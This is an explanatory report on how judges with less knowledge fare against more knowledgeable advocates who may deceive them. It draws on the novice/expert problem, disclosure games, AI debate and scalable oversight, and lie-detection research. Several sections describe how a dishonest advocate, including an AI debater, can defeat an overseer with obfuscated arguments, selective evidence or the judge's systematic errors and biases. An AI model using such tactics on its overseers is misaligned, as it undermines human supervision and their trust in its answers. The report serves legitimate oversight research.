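# Can Nonexperts Tell When a More Knowledgeable Advocate Is Deceiving Them?

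## The judge's problem and how success is measured

People often have to settle a factual question by listening to someone who knows more than they do. A juror listens to expert witnesses, a patient listens to a surgeon, and a person checking an AI system's work reads the system's own explanation. Philosophers, psychologists, legal scholars and computer scientists have all studied how well such listeners do when the speaker may be misleading them. In this report, the *judge* is the person or AI model that must decide what is true and knows less than the speakers. An *advocate* is a better-informed speaker who argues for one answer, true or false.

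The trial over the Morandi bridge in Genoa is a real example. The motorway bridge collapsed on 14 August 2018 and killed 43 people. The German broadcaster DW reported that investigators found that stays on its ninth pillar had fractured after steel and concrete corroded. According to the Italian news agency ANSA (2024), the prosecution and the court-appointed experts blamed the corrosion on years of neglect, while engineers for the defendants proposed a hidden defect from the 1960s or damage from a gantry that workmen were installing just before the collapse. ANSA (2024) also covered later testimony in which three defence engineers accepted that extreme corrosion had broken the cables, but attributed it to construction errors that people on site had known about and kept quiet.

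In July 2026 the court convicted 32 people, as Reuters reported in *Former Italian motorway boss among 32 convicted over Genoa bridge tragedy* (2026), and the defendants can appeal. Nobody can check that verdict against a known right answer, so most measurements of how well judges do come from experiments in which the researchers know the answer beforehand.

### Three different tasks

A listener in that courtroom might be attempting any of three tasks, and people can easily misapply a result about one task to another.

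One task is to tell whether a single speaker is lying. The judge has a statement and perhaps the speaker's manner to go on, and must decide whether the speaker believes the statement. People do this poorly. In laboratory studies they are correct about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But even a juror who could detect every lie would still not know why the bridge fell, since an engineer can be sincere and wrong.

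A judge choosing between two opposed speakers compares their cases. If exactly one of two answers is right, any reason to doubt one side counts in favour of the other, and the judge never has to decide whether anybody lied. Each speaker also has a motive to expose the weak points in the other's case. In real disputes, though, both answers are often partly right. For example, neglect and bad construction could both have contributed to a bridge's collapse.

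A judge may also have to decide how far to trust a single adviser who is usually right. The sensible default is to agree, and the judge can improve on it only by spotting the cases where the adviser is wrong. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that people using an AI system are often in this position, deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Researchers imitate it with *consultancy*, in which a single advocate argues to a judge who may ask questions. They assign the advocate the true answer only half the time, which makes it much less reliable than the advisers most people would keep. *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead studies *open consultancy*, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. A judge who always agrees scores 50% in consultancy but matches the adviser's score in open consultancy.

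### Lies, errors and selected truths

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. An honest error is a false statement that the speaker believes. Psychologists call misleading people with true statements *paltering*. For example, an engineer could mislead a court without lying by correctly saying that a bridge passed one inspection and leaving out the two it later failed.

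Lie-detection studies stage lies, while debate experiments let an advocate mix false claims with selected genuine evidence. In a *debate*, as the term is used here, two equally informed advocates argue for opposing answers before one judge. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), the advocates argued over a question about a science-fiction story that they had read and the judge had not. The advocate with the wrong answer could say false things about the story and choose which quotations to show, but could not forge evidence, because the software marked genuine quotations. Selection mattered a great deal in the consultancies that the same researchers ran for comparison. In 52% of the cases where the judge went wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant.

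*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that the framing of truthful evidence can shape how an overseer interprets it, so checking quotations does not remove the difficulty. Honest error gets the least attention in these designs. Open consultancy comes closest to testing it, because an AI adviser that picks its own answer will sometimes pick a wrong one without being told to deceive.

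### What the judge lacks

The *knowledge gap* is what the advocate knows and the judge doesn't, and it takes three forms. The judge may lack information, such as an inspection report or the text of a story. The judge may lack skill, as would a juror who had every document in the Genoa case but didn't know how to read a corrosion survey. Or the judge may start with a mistaken belief, for instance that any bridge still standing after fifty years must have been built well.

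These call for different remedies. A well-chosen quotation can supply missing information, but it does little for someone who cannot follow the reasoning that connects it to the answer. A mistaken belief is worse than ignorance in one respect, because the truthful advocate starts behind and the dishonest one can agree with what the judge already thinks. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) therefore requires recording the judge's *prior belief*, meaning what the judge thought before hearing anyone. Otherwise, a judge who ends with the right answer may have held it all along.

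In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, the judges differed from the debaters mainly in how much information they had. The judges began with no strong opinions (in 91% of debates, the judge's opening probability was between 45% and 55%). Michael and colleagues acknowledge that larger gaps, or gaps in reasoning skill, might produce different results. The early theory of debate instead assumed that the AI could carry out computations that are beyond a human. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that an AI's advantage probably lies less in computation than in the ability to learn facts about the world that humans have not learned.

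### Goldman's novice and two experts

Can someone without expertise ever have good grounds for believing one expert over another? Plato raised a version of the question in the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can distinguish a real doctor from a pretender. The philosopher Alvin Goldman gave it its modern form. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers a novice who must choose between two disagreeing experts and has no time or means to become an expert first. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had called a layperson's reliance on experts blind. Goldman thinks that this is too pessimistic, and lists five sources of evidence that the novice might use:

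- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people qualified to assess expertise, including formal credentials
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Experts' arguments seem to offer a novice little help, because much of what an expert says is *esoteric*: it belongs to the speciality, and the novice cannot check it. The novice also cannot judge how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. So the novice rarely gets *direct* justification, which requires good grounds for believing the premises and for thinking that they support the conclusion. Goldman proposes that the exchange may still provide *indirect* justification. Suppose one engineer answers every point the other makes, while the other leaves several points unanswered. A juror can notice this without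 understanding metallurgy. A plausible explanation is that the first engineer knows more, which would make that engineer more likely to be right.

Goldman concedes that a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can look better informed without being so. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, goes further and expects well-prepared debaters to outshine genuine experts every time, unless the experts are skilled debaters too. Levy accepts that Goldman's five criteria identify reliable experts but denies that novices can apply them without the expertise they lack. Neither philosopher measures how far polished presentation can make up for a bad case, which is an empirical question.

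The number of experts who endorse a claim can also mislead a novice, because their opinions may not be independent. Suppose an expert endorses a claim 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. If the novice starts at even odds, this expert's endorsement moves the odds to 4 to 1, or 80%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same view independently moves them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. If the second expert is instead a disciple who repeats whatever the first one says, the odds stay at 4 to 1. Goldman's general condition is that a second opinion adds weight only if the second expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that the underlying principle about non-independent opinions is not true in general, and that Goldman's formal argument for it makes an illegitimate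 assumption. Levy has the more practical worry that scientists properly rely on one another all the time, and an outsider is badly placed to tell when they do so too much.

Information about interests is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors and 5% of those with drug-company sponsors, a difference that could arise even if no author lied.

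Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone standing in the right place on the day can see whether the prediction was correct. However, novices don't always have access to track records. A juror in a civil trial, for example, cannot research the witnesses' past performance.

Judges in debate experiments can't use most of this list. Michael and colleagues hid the advocates' identities from the judge, gave both advocates the same story and randomly assigned the answer each would defend, so the judge had only the arguments to go on, without credentials, track records or head-counts. Goldman's indirect inference also changes. When both advocates have the same information, a lopsided exchange is poor evidence about who knows more, but it may be good evidence about which answer is easier to defend.

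### Reading an accuracy figure

A judge's accuracy is the share of questions the judge answers correctly, and it means little without some comparisons. *Chance* is the accuracy expected from guessing, which is 50% with two possible answers and 25% with four. The *unaided baseline* is the judge's accuracy without an advocate, which can differ from chance. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked judges to pick between two answers about stories they had not seen. Given only the question and the two answers, people were right 60% of the time and AI models 48%. Comparing the people's later scores with 50% would therefore overstate the advocates' contribution by ten points.

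When there is a single adviser, another comparison is the score a judge would get by always *deferring*. The *ceiling* is the accuracy of someone who has the advocates' information. It is usually below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong official answer. Michael and colleagues estimated theirs at about 92.5%, using the debaters' ratings of whether the official answers were correct.

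In each of the invented cases below, the questions have two possible answers and the judge is right 75% of the time.

| Case | Unaided baseline | Always deferring | Ceiling | What 75% amounts to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposed advocates, unfamiliar subject | 50% | no single adviser | 90% | Success: the judge gains 25 of a possible 40 points |
| Two opposed advocates, familiar subject | 80% | no single adviser | 95% | Failure: the judge does better alone |
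| One adviser who is right 90% of the time | 55% | 90% | 95% | Failure: the judge does better by always agreeing |
| One adviser who defends the false answer half the time | 50% | 50% | 78% | Success: the judge nearly reaches the ceiling |

In the row where the adviser is right 90% of the time, the judge scores 20 points above the unaided baseline but still does badly, because accepting every answer would have scored 90%. Over 100 questions, this adviser makes ten mistakes. A judge who caught all ten would have to reject 25 correct answers to finish with a score of 75.

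Accuracy also doesn't measure how sure the judge was. *Calibration* is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. A calibrated judge who reports 80% confidence is right 80% of the time. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues ran, judges who reported at least 95% confidence were right 88% of the time. They were overconfident in the cases where a judge is least likely to look further.

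To encourage honest reporting, the same researchers scored each judge by the formula log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability the judge finally assigned to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who says 50% and stops at once scores −1. Reporting 90% for an answer scores about −0.15 if it is right and −3.3 if it is wrong, so exaggerating confidence lowers the average score. Judges of human consultancies chose correctly 74% of the time, but their average score was −1.24, worse than if they had said 50% and stopped at once. The penalty for continuing explains at most about 0.2 of the 1.24 points lost. Before that penalty, a judge with the same accuracy who reported 74% every time would have averaged about −0.83, and misplaced confidence accounts for the remaining difference.

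### Why overseers of AI systems face this problem

People who supervise an AI system become judges in this sense whenever the system has information they lack. A common training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses people's ratings to steer a model towards answers they rate highly. Michael and colleagues warn that if the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, this method trains models merely to sound truthful. *Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot check unaided. One such method is debate, which was first proposed as a formal game between two AI systems. Some of this research aims to improve training. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether a weaker judge gives more accurate rewards after a debate than after a consultancy or after seeing the answer alone. Other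 work concerns people who must decide whether to rely on a finished system's answer.

Researchers cannot score a judge on questions that nobody can answer, so they create the knowledge gap artificially. In this design, known as *sandwiching*, the judge knows less than the advocates, but the experimenters know the correct answers. Michael and colleagues withheld the story from the judge and chose questions that most readers given only 45 seconds with the story had answered incorrectly and all readers given unlimited time had answered correctly. Because people could answer these questions, applying the results to an AI system that knows more than any human is an extrapolation.

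## What theory predicts about judges who hear interested experts

A judge who cannot check an advocate's knowledge can still ask why the advocate chose to present one fact and not another. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied how much this reasoning can help a decision maker who depends on people who know the facts and care only about what is decided. In their model, advocates can withhold facts but cannot forge them. Michael and colleagues partly imposed this restriction in their debates by having software mark genuine quotations.

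### What a judge can infer from silence

Suppose a product's quality is a whole number from 1 to 5, with each number equally likely. The seller has a certificate that states the number and can either show it or withhold it. The buyer wants to estimate the quality correctly, while the seller wants the estimate to be as high as possible.

A trusting buyer who sees no certificate might guess 3, the average of the five numbers. But sellers with a 4 or a 5 gain by showing their certificates, so the silent ones must have a 1, 2 or 3, which average 2. Once buyers guess 2, a seller with a 3 also gains by showing the certificate, and the same reasoning applies to the sellers who are still silent.

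| Buyer's estimate when the seller is silent | Sellers who gain by showing the certificate | Average quality of the remaining sellers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 and 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3, 4 and 5 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 1 |

A buyer who follows this reasoning to the end treats silence as a sign of the worst quality. Every seller with anything better than a 1 then shows the certificate, and the buyer learns the truth from one self-interested advocate. Economists call this *unravelling*. Milgrom and Roberts concluded that a sufficiently sophisticated judge may not need a second advocate.

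That judge, however, has to know both what the advocate wants and which facts the advocate holds. Suppose half of all sellers never had their product tested. Sellers with a 1 or a 2 can then stay silent and pass as untested. Of every ten sellers, five have no certificate and an average quality of 3, one has a 1, and one has a 2. Those seven stay silent, and their average quality is 18/7, or about 2.6. A perfectly rational buyer therefore guesses 2.6 when a seller is silent, so a seller with a 2 has no reason to speak up. Jurors are often in this position. For example, an engineer who doesn't mention a corrosion survey may have suppressed one or may never have commissioned one.

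Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, gives the example of a furnace salesman whose chart shows that one model has a lower lifetime cost. The chart may be accurate but leave out repairs. A customer who knows about furnaces will notice the omission, but one who doesn't know that furnaces of this type need frequent repairs won't know to ask about them. Unravelling works best for a judge who already knows what questions to ask, so it is less useful to the people who most need help.

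### How competition can replace sophistication

If a rival manufacturer holds the same certificate and wants the buyer's estimate to be low, the buyer can be completely naive and guess 3 unless somebody produces the certificate. The seller produces it if the number is 4 or 5, and the rival produces it if the number is 1 or 2. If the number is 3, neither has a reason to produce it, and the guess is right. The buyer gets the correct answer every time without thinking about anyone's motives.

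Milgrom and Roberts proved a more general version, which requires that whenever the judge would otherwise settle on a wrong decision, at least one advocate prefers the correct decision and holds the evidence for it. Adding advocates does not guarantee that this condition is met. Two sellers who both profit from a high estimate will both hide a 2. Likewise, defendants might blame one another for poor maintenance and still all want to hide an inspection report that damages them all.

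Access to the evidence matters as much as opposed interests. If only the seller has the certificate, the rival can complain but cannot produce it, and the naive buyer goes back to guessing 3. Experimenters usually avoid this problem by giving both advocates the same material, while litigants have to rely on rules that force the other side to hand over documents.

The judge must also understand the evidence when they see it, so the result is much less reassuring for a judge who lacks skill than for one who lacks only information.

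### Whether people are suspicious enough

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested unravelling with a laboratory game much like the example of the seller and the certificate. A sender privately saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could reveal it or stay silent, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. The sender earned more when the guess was high, and the receiver earned more when it was accurate. If everyone had followed the unravelling argument to its end, senders would have revealed every number above 1.

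Senders revealed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Jin and colleagues also asked participants about their beliefs, and the answers help to explain why. How much senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to react, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence. Their guesses followed from their stated beliefs, so they seem to have misjudged the silent senders.

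This task was about as easy as such a problem can be, because the receivers knew the possible numbers, knew that the sender had seen one, and knew what the sender wanted. A juror may know none of the equivalent facts. However, Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism among receivers who did not get repeated feedback, so experience might reduce it. A professional buyer gets such experience, but a juror who hears one case and never learns whether the verdict was correct does not.

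### Debate as a formal game

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked what happens when advocates can lie. In their game, two AI systems each state an answer to a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues treat as a question for experiments.

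Unlike in trials and most debate experiments, the advocates choose which answers to defend and may both choose the same one, so the rules don't force anyone to argue for a falsehood. The debate still requires some evidence that can't be forged. Irving and colleagues point out that two advocates cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin.

They illustrate the game with a choice of holiday. One advocate recommends Alaska, and the other recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alaska's advocate replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bali's advocate answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge could have felt sure of Bali, then of Alaska, then of Bali again. The debate therefore ends when one advocate has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind, rather than when the judge feels confident.

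The advocates follow a single line of dispute rather than listing every consideration about the two places, and the judge relies on each of them to choose the most damaging reply available. An amateur watching two professionals play the board game Go relies on the players in a similar way. The amateur cannot evaluate the moves but can count the score at the end, and the winner is probably the better player.

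A dispute over a ledger shows how much work this can save. Suppose a ledger has 1,024 entries and the judge has time to look up only one. One advocate says the entries add up to £512,900, and the other says £512,400, which is correct.

1. Each advocate states a total for entries 1 to 512 and a total for entries 513 to 1,024. The judge checks that each advocate's two figures add up to that advocate's overall total.
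2. Since the overall totals differ, the advocates must disagree about at least one half. Say they agree about the lower half and differ by £500 about the upper half. The debate moves to entries 513 to 1,024.
3. They split those 512 entries into two groups of 256 and repeat the procedure. Successive halvings leave 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 and 2 entries in dispute, and the tenth halving leaves one.
4. The dishonest advocate now has to say that entry 700, for example, is £950, while the honest one says £450. The judge looks it up and finds £450.

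Spreading the extra £500 across many entries would not have helped the dishonest advocate. Whichever half the debate moved into would still have contained part of the false amount, and the last halving would have attached that part to a single entry. Doubling the ledger adds only one halving, so about a million entries would need 20 and about a billion would need 30. Irving and colleagues use the same method to settle how many prime numbers there are below a very large limit, with the judge testing a single number at the end.

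Their general result comes from complexity theory, the part of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Let *H* be a judge who can quickly check a short exchange about a question *q* and return 1 for yes or 0 for no. With one advocate, the judge can confirm a "yes" if the advocate can give a statement *x* for which *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1. Problems whose "yes" answers can be confirmed this way form the class NP. Sudoku is an example, because a completed grid is easy to check even when it is hard to find.

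With an opponent, the answer is yes if there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of rounds can grow at a manageable rate with the size of the question, the judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a manageable amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem assumes that both sides play perfectly and the judge makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues describe the mathematics as an analogy and do not expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

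A single wrong entry makes a ledger's total wrong, so an advocate disputing the total wins by exposing one error. But an ordinary expert argument, such as one for a medical diagnosis, may rest on ten weak clues and can survive the loss of one. Irving and colleagues suggest that advocates state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak clue only if the advocate has overstated it. They concede that people often find such probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

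### A small test with opposed advocates

Irving and colleagues ran an experiment that is close to a disclosure game with two competing senders. Two programs, the advocates, had access to an image of a handwritten digit that a third program, the judge, had to identify. Each advocate claimed a digit, and then they took turns revealing pixels, up to a total of four or six. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The judge had been trained on randomly chosen pixels, so it did not account for the advocates' motives and was naive in Milgrom and Roberts's sense.

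The unsophisticated judge identified 59.4% of the digits from six random pixels. In debates with six pixels, the honest advocate won on 88.9% of the images, where a win required beating all nine possible lies. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% without debate and 85.2% with it.

Much of the gain depended on making the liar name a false digit at the start. In another version, the liar did not have to name a digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one. The honest advocate's success rate then fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four. A defendant who only has to cast doubt on the prosecution's account has a similar freedom. The experiment cannot show how people would fare, because it involved no language and the advocates chose their pixels by searching through possible games with full access to the judge.

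### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

In the ledger dispute, the honest advocate always knows which half contains the false figure, because anyone with enough time can add up the entries. The original theorem guaranteed this by assuming that the advocates have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents more realistic protocols, in which the honest side can win with a manageable number of computing steps, even against a dishonest side that uses exponentially many.

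A difficulty remains when an advocate reaches an answer in a way the judge cannot follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 essay, explains that some computations are short for an AI system but become far too long to produce when every step must be simple enough for a person to judge. The advocates can then explore only small parts of the long version, and the honest one may not know which parts to examine.

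In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported this problem in debates between people about physics questions, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters could evade questions or shift the meaning of ambiguous words, and the researchers devised rules against those tactics. They found no rule against what they called *obfuscated arguments*, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which some step is wrong but neither debater knows which.

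They illustrate the idea with RSA-2048, a number 617 digits long. Mathematicians know that it is a product of smaller primes, but nobody has published what they are. Suppose a dishonest advocate claims that it has no such factors, picks some number *X*, and argues first that there is no prime factor below *X* and then that there is none above it. At least one step must be false. To say which, the honest advocate would have to know something about where the factors lie, and anyone who could reliably identify a false step could find the factors. The honest advocate can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere, but the dishonest advocate can say the same about the honest side's proof.

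Barnes and Christiano do not think that this particular example would defeat a debate, since the honest side might convince the judge that finding factors is known to be hard. They were more troubled by the physics arguments, which had no such giveaway. Their recipe for constructing one is simple:

1. Start with the answer that you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that would probably be true if your answer were right, and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong.
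3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Defend the new claim in the same way, and repeat.

After enough repetitions, the advocate has either arrived at something true or accumulated several false assumptions that make the false answer easy to defend.

Random checks give the judge little protection if a single error can invalidate the argument. A judge who checks ten of an argument's 100 steps at random has a 10% chance of finding the one false step. If 20 steps had to be false for the argument to fail, ten checks would find at least one of them about 90% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore concluded that judges can trust arguments that are short enough to search, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong, which is a much narrower range than PSPACE.

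The honest side's arguments were also unwieldy. Some had reached about 30 sub-claims before they were half written. At the points on which the debaters ultimately disagreed, the largest gap was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence, and a judge often had to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano support their case with worked examples and do not measure how often the tactic wins. The examples are still evidence against the hope that lies are generally easy to refute, because the honest debater knew the conclusion was false but could not prove it.

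Human experts have the same trouble with laypeople. Barnes and Christiano observe that the situations in which an expert can be justifiably 90% confident far outnumber those in which the expert could write out an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. An experienced surgeon may recognise a bad plan because it resembles dozens of earlier cases. If a rival defends the plan with a long and plausible argument, the surgeon may be unable to point to a specific step that is wrong.

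### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to spare the honest side from having to find the flaw. One advocate, the *prover*, breaks a claim into smaller claims. The other, the *estimator*, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, without having to identify a false one. The prover must then challenge one of these estimates, and the debate continues on that claim.

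If the dishonest argument has one false step among 100, the estimator can assign each step a 99% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the argument no longer supports its conclusion. To rescue it, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are wrong, but would struggle to do so because the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either.

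The rule could also defeat an honest prover. Suppose that all 100 steps are true and the estimator again gives each one 99%. The prover knows that the estimates are slightly low, but a judge would have to distinguish 99% from 100% to agree. The protocol therefore requires *stability*, which means that small errors in the probabilities of the parts must not change the conclusion much. A claim supported by several separate lines of evidence could meet this condition, but a long argument whose steps must all be true generally would not. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' proof doesn't show how many of the questions that people care about have stable arguments. This matters because Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can also be long and fragile.

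### When the judge makes mistakes

All these results assume that the judge gets the basic checks right, or at least that the judge's errors don't systematically help the dishonest side. Milgrom and Roberts's buyer correctly reads the certificate, and the judge of the ledger correctly reads the last entry. Irving and colleagues worried about *belief bias*, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. They suggested that debate works well above some threshold of judging ability, but left open whether people reach it. Irving and the philosopher Amanda Askell took up this question in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which called for experiments with people in all the roles.

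A high average accuracy may not be enough. Suppose the judge of the ledger misreads only one entry, a smudged £450 that looks like £950. This judge would be right 99.9% of the time on randomly chosen entries. But the dishonest advocate decides where to put the false £500. By always placing it in the half that contains the smudged entry, the advocate can steer the dispute to that entry and win every time. The honest advocate can't move it elsewhere, because the two sides agree about everything else.

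Something like this happened in the experiment with handwritten digits. The judge's errors were spread fairly widely when it saw random pixels, but the successful lies in debates were concentrated on 8 and 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rules of evidence were responsible, because advocates could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so an honest one could not show that a stroke needed for an 8 was missing. Advocates can also exploit the weaknesses of human judges. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), judges sided with the debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 written responses, or 62%.

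Irving and colleagues suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of seven about 71%. However, if an advocate finds a question on which each judge is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy further, and a majority of seven is right just 29% of the time.

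*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* summarises an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors can let the dishonest side win and that diverse juries may reduce this risk. The ledger shows why diversity could matter more than the number of judges. If three judges each misread a different entry, an advocate can lead the dispute to any one of those entries but will deceive only one judge, and the other two will outvote that judge. If all three misread the same entry, the advocate wins unanimously, and adding more judges who misread it would not change the result.

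## Laboratory studies of lie detection

In most lie-detection experiments, the judge watches or listens to a stranger for about a minute and then decides whether that person is lying. The judge has nothing to check, whereas in the models of disclosure and debate the judge could always check something in the end, such as a certificate or one entry in a ledger.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 reports of lie detection experiments, in which 24,483 judges assessed statements by 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged one statement from each of 16 speakers, and half of the statements were lies. The judges had no training or polygraph and could not look anything up.

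On average, participants were right 54% of the time. They recognised 61% of the true statements as true and 47% of the lies as lies. Few experiments found an average far from 54%. After allowing for chance variation among small groups of participants, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the standard deviation of accuracy between studies was about 4.5 percentage points. Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people who assessed the same statements.

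American courts tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour, but seeing a speaker did little to help people detect lies. Participants who watched silent video were right about 50.5% of the time, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker. Appearance could also count against honest people. On silent video, participants believed 54% of the statements by speakers with no special incentive to be believed, and 47% of those by speakers who badly wanted to be believed. Bond and DePaulo suspect that people who are afraid of not being believed start to resemble the popular image of a liar, whether or not they are lying.

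They also object to calling the ability trivial. It comes to about 0.4 standard deviations when measured against the differences between judges, a medium-sized effect that is larger than roughly 60% of the effects social psychologists have measured. But an effect of that size can still be nearly useless for deciding whether a particular witness is lying.

### When lies are rare

Outside the laboratory, lies seldom make up half of what people hear. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 statements are lies, and that a judge correctly identifies 47% of lies and 61% of truths, the average rates.

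| | Judged to be lies | Judged to be true |
|---|---|---|
| 100 lies | 47 | 53 |
| 900 true statements | 351 | 549 |

Of the 398 statements the judge calls lies, only 47 (about 12%) are lies. Since 10% of all the statements are lies, the judge's accusation adds very little information. A verdict of "true" adds just as little, because 91% of the statements judged true are true, compared with 90% of all statements.

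The judge is right about 596 of the 1,000 statements, or 60%. Someone who believed everybody would judge 900 correctly. In the general formula given by the communication researcher Timothy Levine, total accuracy is the accuracy for truths times the share of statements that are true, plus the accuracy for lies times the share that are lies. With Bond and DePaulo's rates, total accuracy runs from 61% when everyone is honest to 47% when everyone lies. This calculation assumes that judges are equally suspicious everywhere, which is doubtful, since people have some idea of where to expect lies.

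More suspicion would not necessarily make judges more accurate. In experiments where judges caught more of the lies, they also tended to disbelieve more of the truths. Their overall accuracy had practically no relation to how often they believed people.

### Comparing a liar with a truth-teller

A judge who hears two opposed speakers, and knows that exactly one is lying, can identify the liar as whichever speaker seems less honest, without deciding how suspicious to be. Signal-detection theory, a standard mathematical treatment of decisions made on uncertain evidence, gives an estimate of how much this would help.

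The model represents the judge's impression of each statement as a number, with higher numbers for statements that seem more dishonest. Lies produce slightly higher numbers than truths on average, but the two groups overlap heavily. The quantity *d′* ("d-prime") is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations.

1. Judges called 47% of lies and 39% of truths lies. On a normal curve, these percentages correspond to −0.08 and −0.28, so *d′* is about 0.20.
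2. When the judge compares one liar with one truth-teller, the difference between the two impressions has an average of *d′* and a standard deviation of √2.
3. The liar therefore seems more dishonest with probability Φ(*d′*/√2), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal curve that lies below *x*. With *d′* = 0.20, this is Φ(0.14), or about 56%.

Bond and DePaulo's own average of the *d′* values from separate groups of judges was slightly higher, at 0.24, which would give 57% accuracy. An unbiased judge who assessed single statements with a *d′* of 0.20 would be right 54% of the time, so hearing a second speaker adds about two percentage points. A judge comparing two speakers would need a *d′* of about 0.95, almost five times as large as 0.20, to be right 75% of the time.

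The calculation assumes that impressions follow a normal curve with the same spread for lies and truths, that the judge favours neither speaker beforehand, and that the impressions of the two speakers are independent. Independence could fail if both speakers describe the same event, because the contrast might make a weak story easier to notice. The model also leaves out anything that one speaker reveals about the other. A second speaker who only tells a different story helps the judge very little, but an advocate in a debate can also point to a document that contradicts the opponent, which gives the judge evidence that neither speaker's manner would have supplied.

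### Wrong cues or weak cues

Researchers have offered two explanations for the low average accuracy. One is that people look for the wrong signs. In 51 of 58 countries surveyed, the most common belief about liars was that they avert their gaze, which is false. The other is that liars behave so much like truth-tellers that there is little difference to detect. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tried to distinguish between these explanations.

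They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people infer something they can't see from signs that they can. If certain errors are unrelated, the model splits a judge's accuracy into three factors:

accuracy = predictability of lying × predictability of judgments × matching

All four quantities are correlations, for which 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The predictability of lying is how well a statistical formula can identify liars from their behaviour. The predictability of judgments is how well a similar formula can identify the people whom judges will call liars. Matching is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, so it is high when judges respond to roughly the behaviour that really distinguishes liars. Hartwig and Bond obtained these values:

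0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The smallest factor is the predictability of lying. If judges matched their judgments perfectly to the real signs of lying, their accuracy would rise only from 0.21 to 0.23, whereas doubling the predictability of lying would raise it to 0.42. In 249 studies of other kinds of human judgment, the corresponding predictability averaged 0.80, so lying is unusually hard to infer from behaviour.

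Hartwig and Bond calculated the figure of 0.93 from the other three, assuming that the errors of the two formulas are uncorrelated. If those errors are as correlated as in other research with the lens model, matching would be between 0.73 and 0.86. Judges could then gain more by attending to better signs, but the weakness of the signs would still limit their accuracy more than their choice of signs would.

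A direct comparison of 57 signs led to the same conclusion. Signs more closely related to lying also tended to be more closely related to judges' suspicions. People seem to misreport what influences them, because eye contact was only weakly related to their judgments (−0.15).

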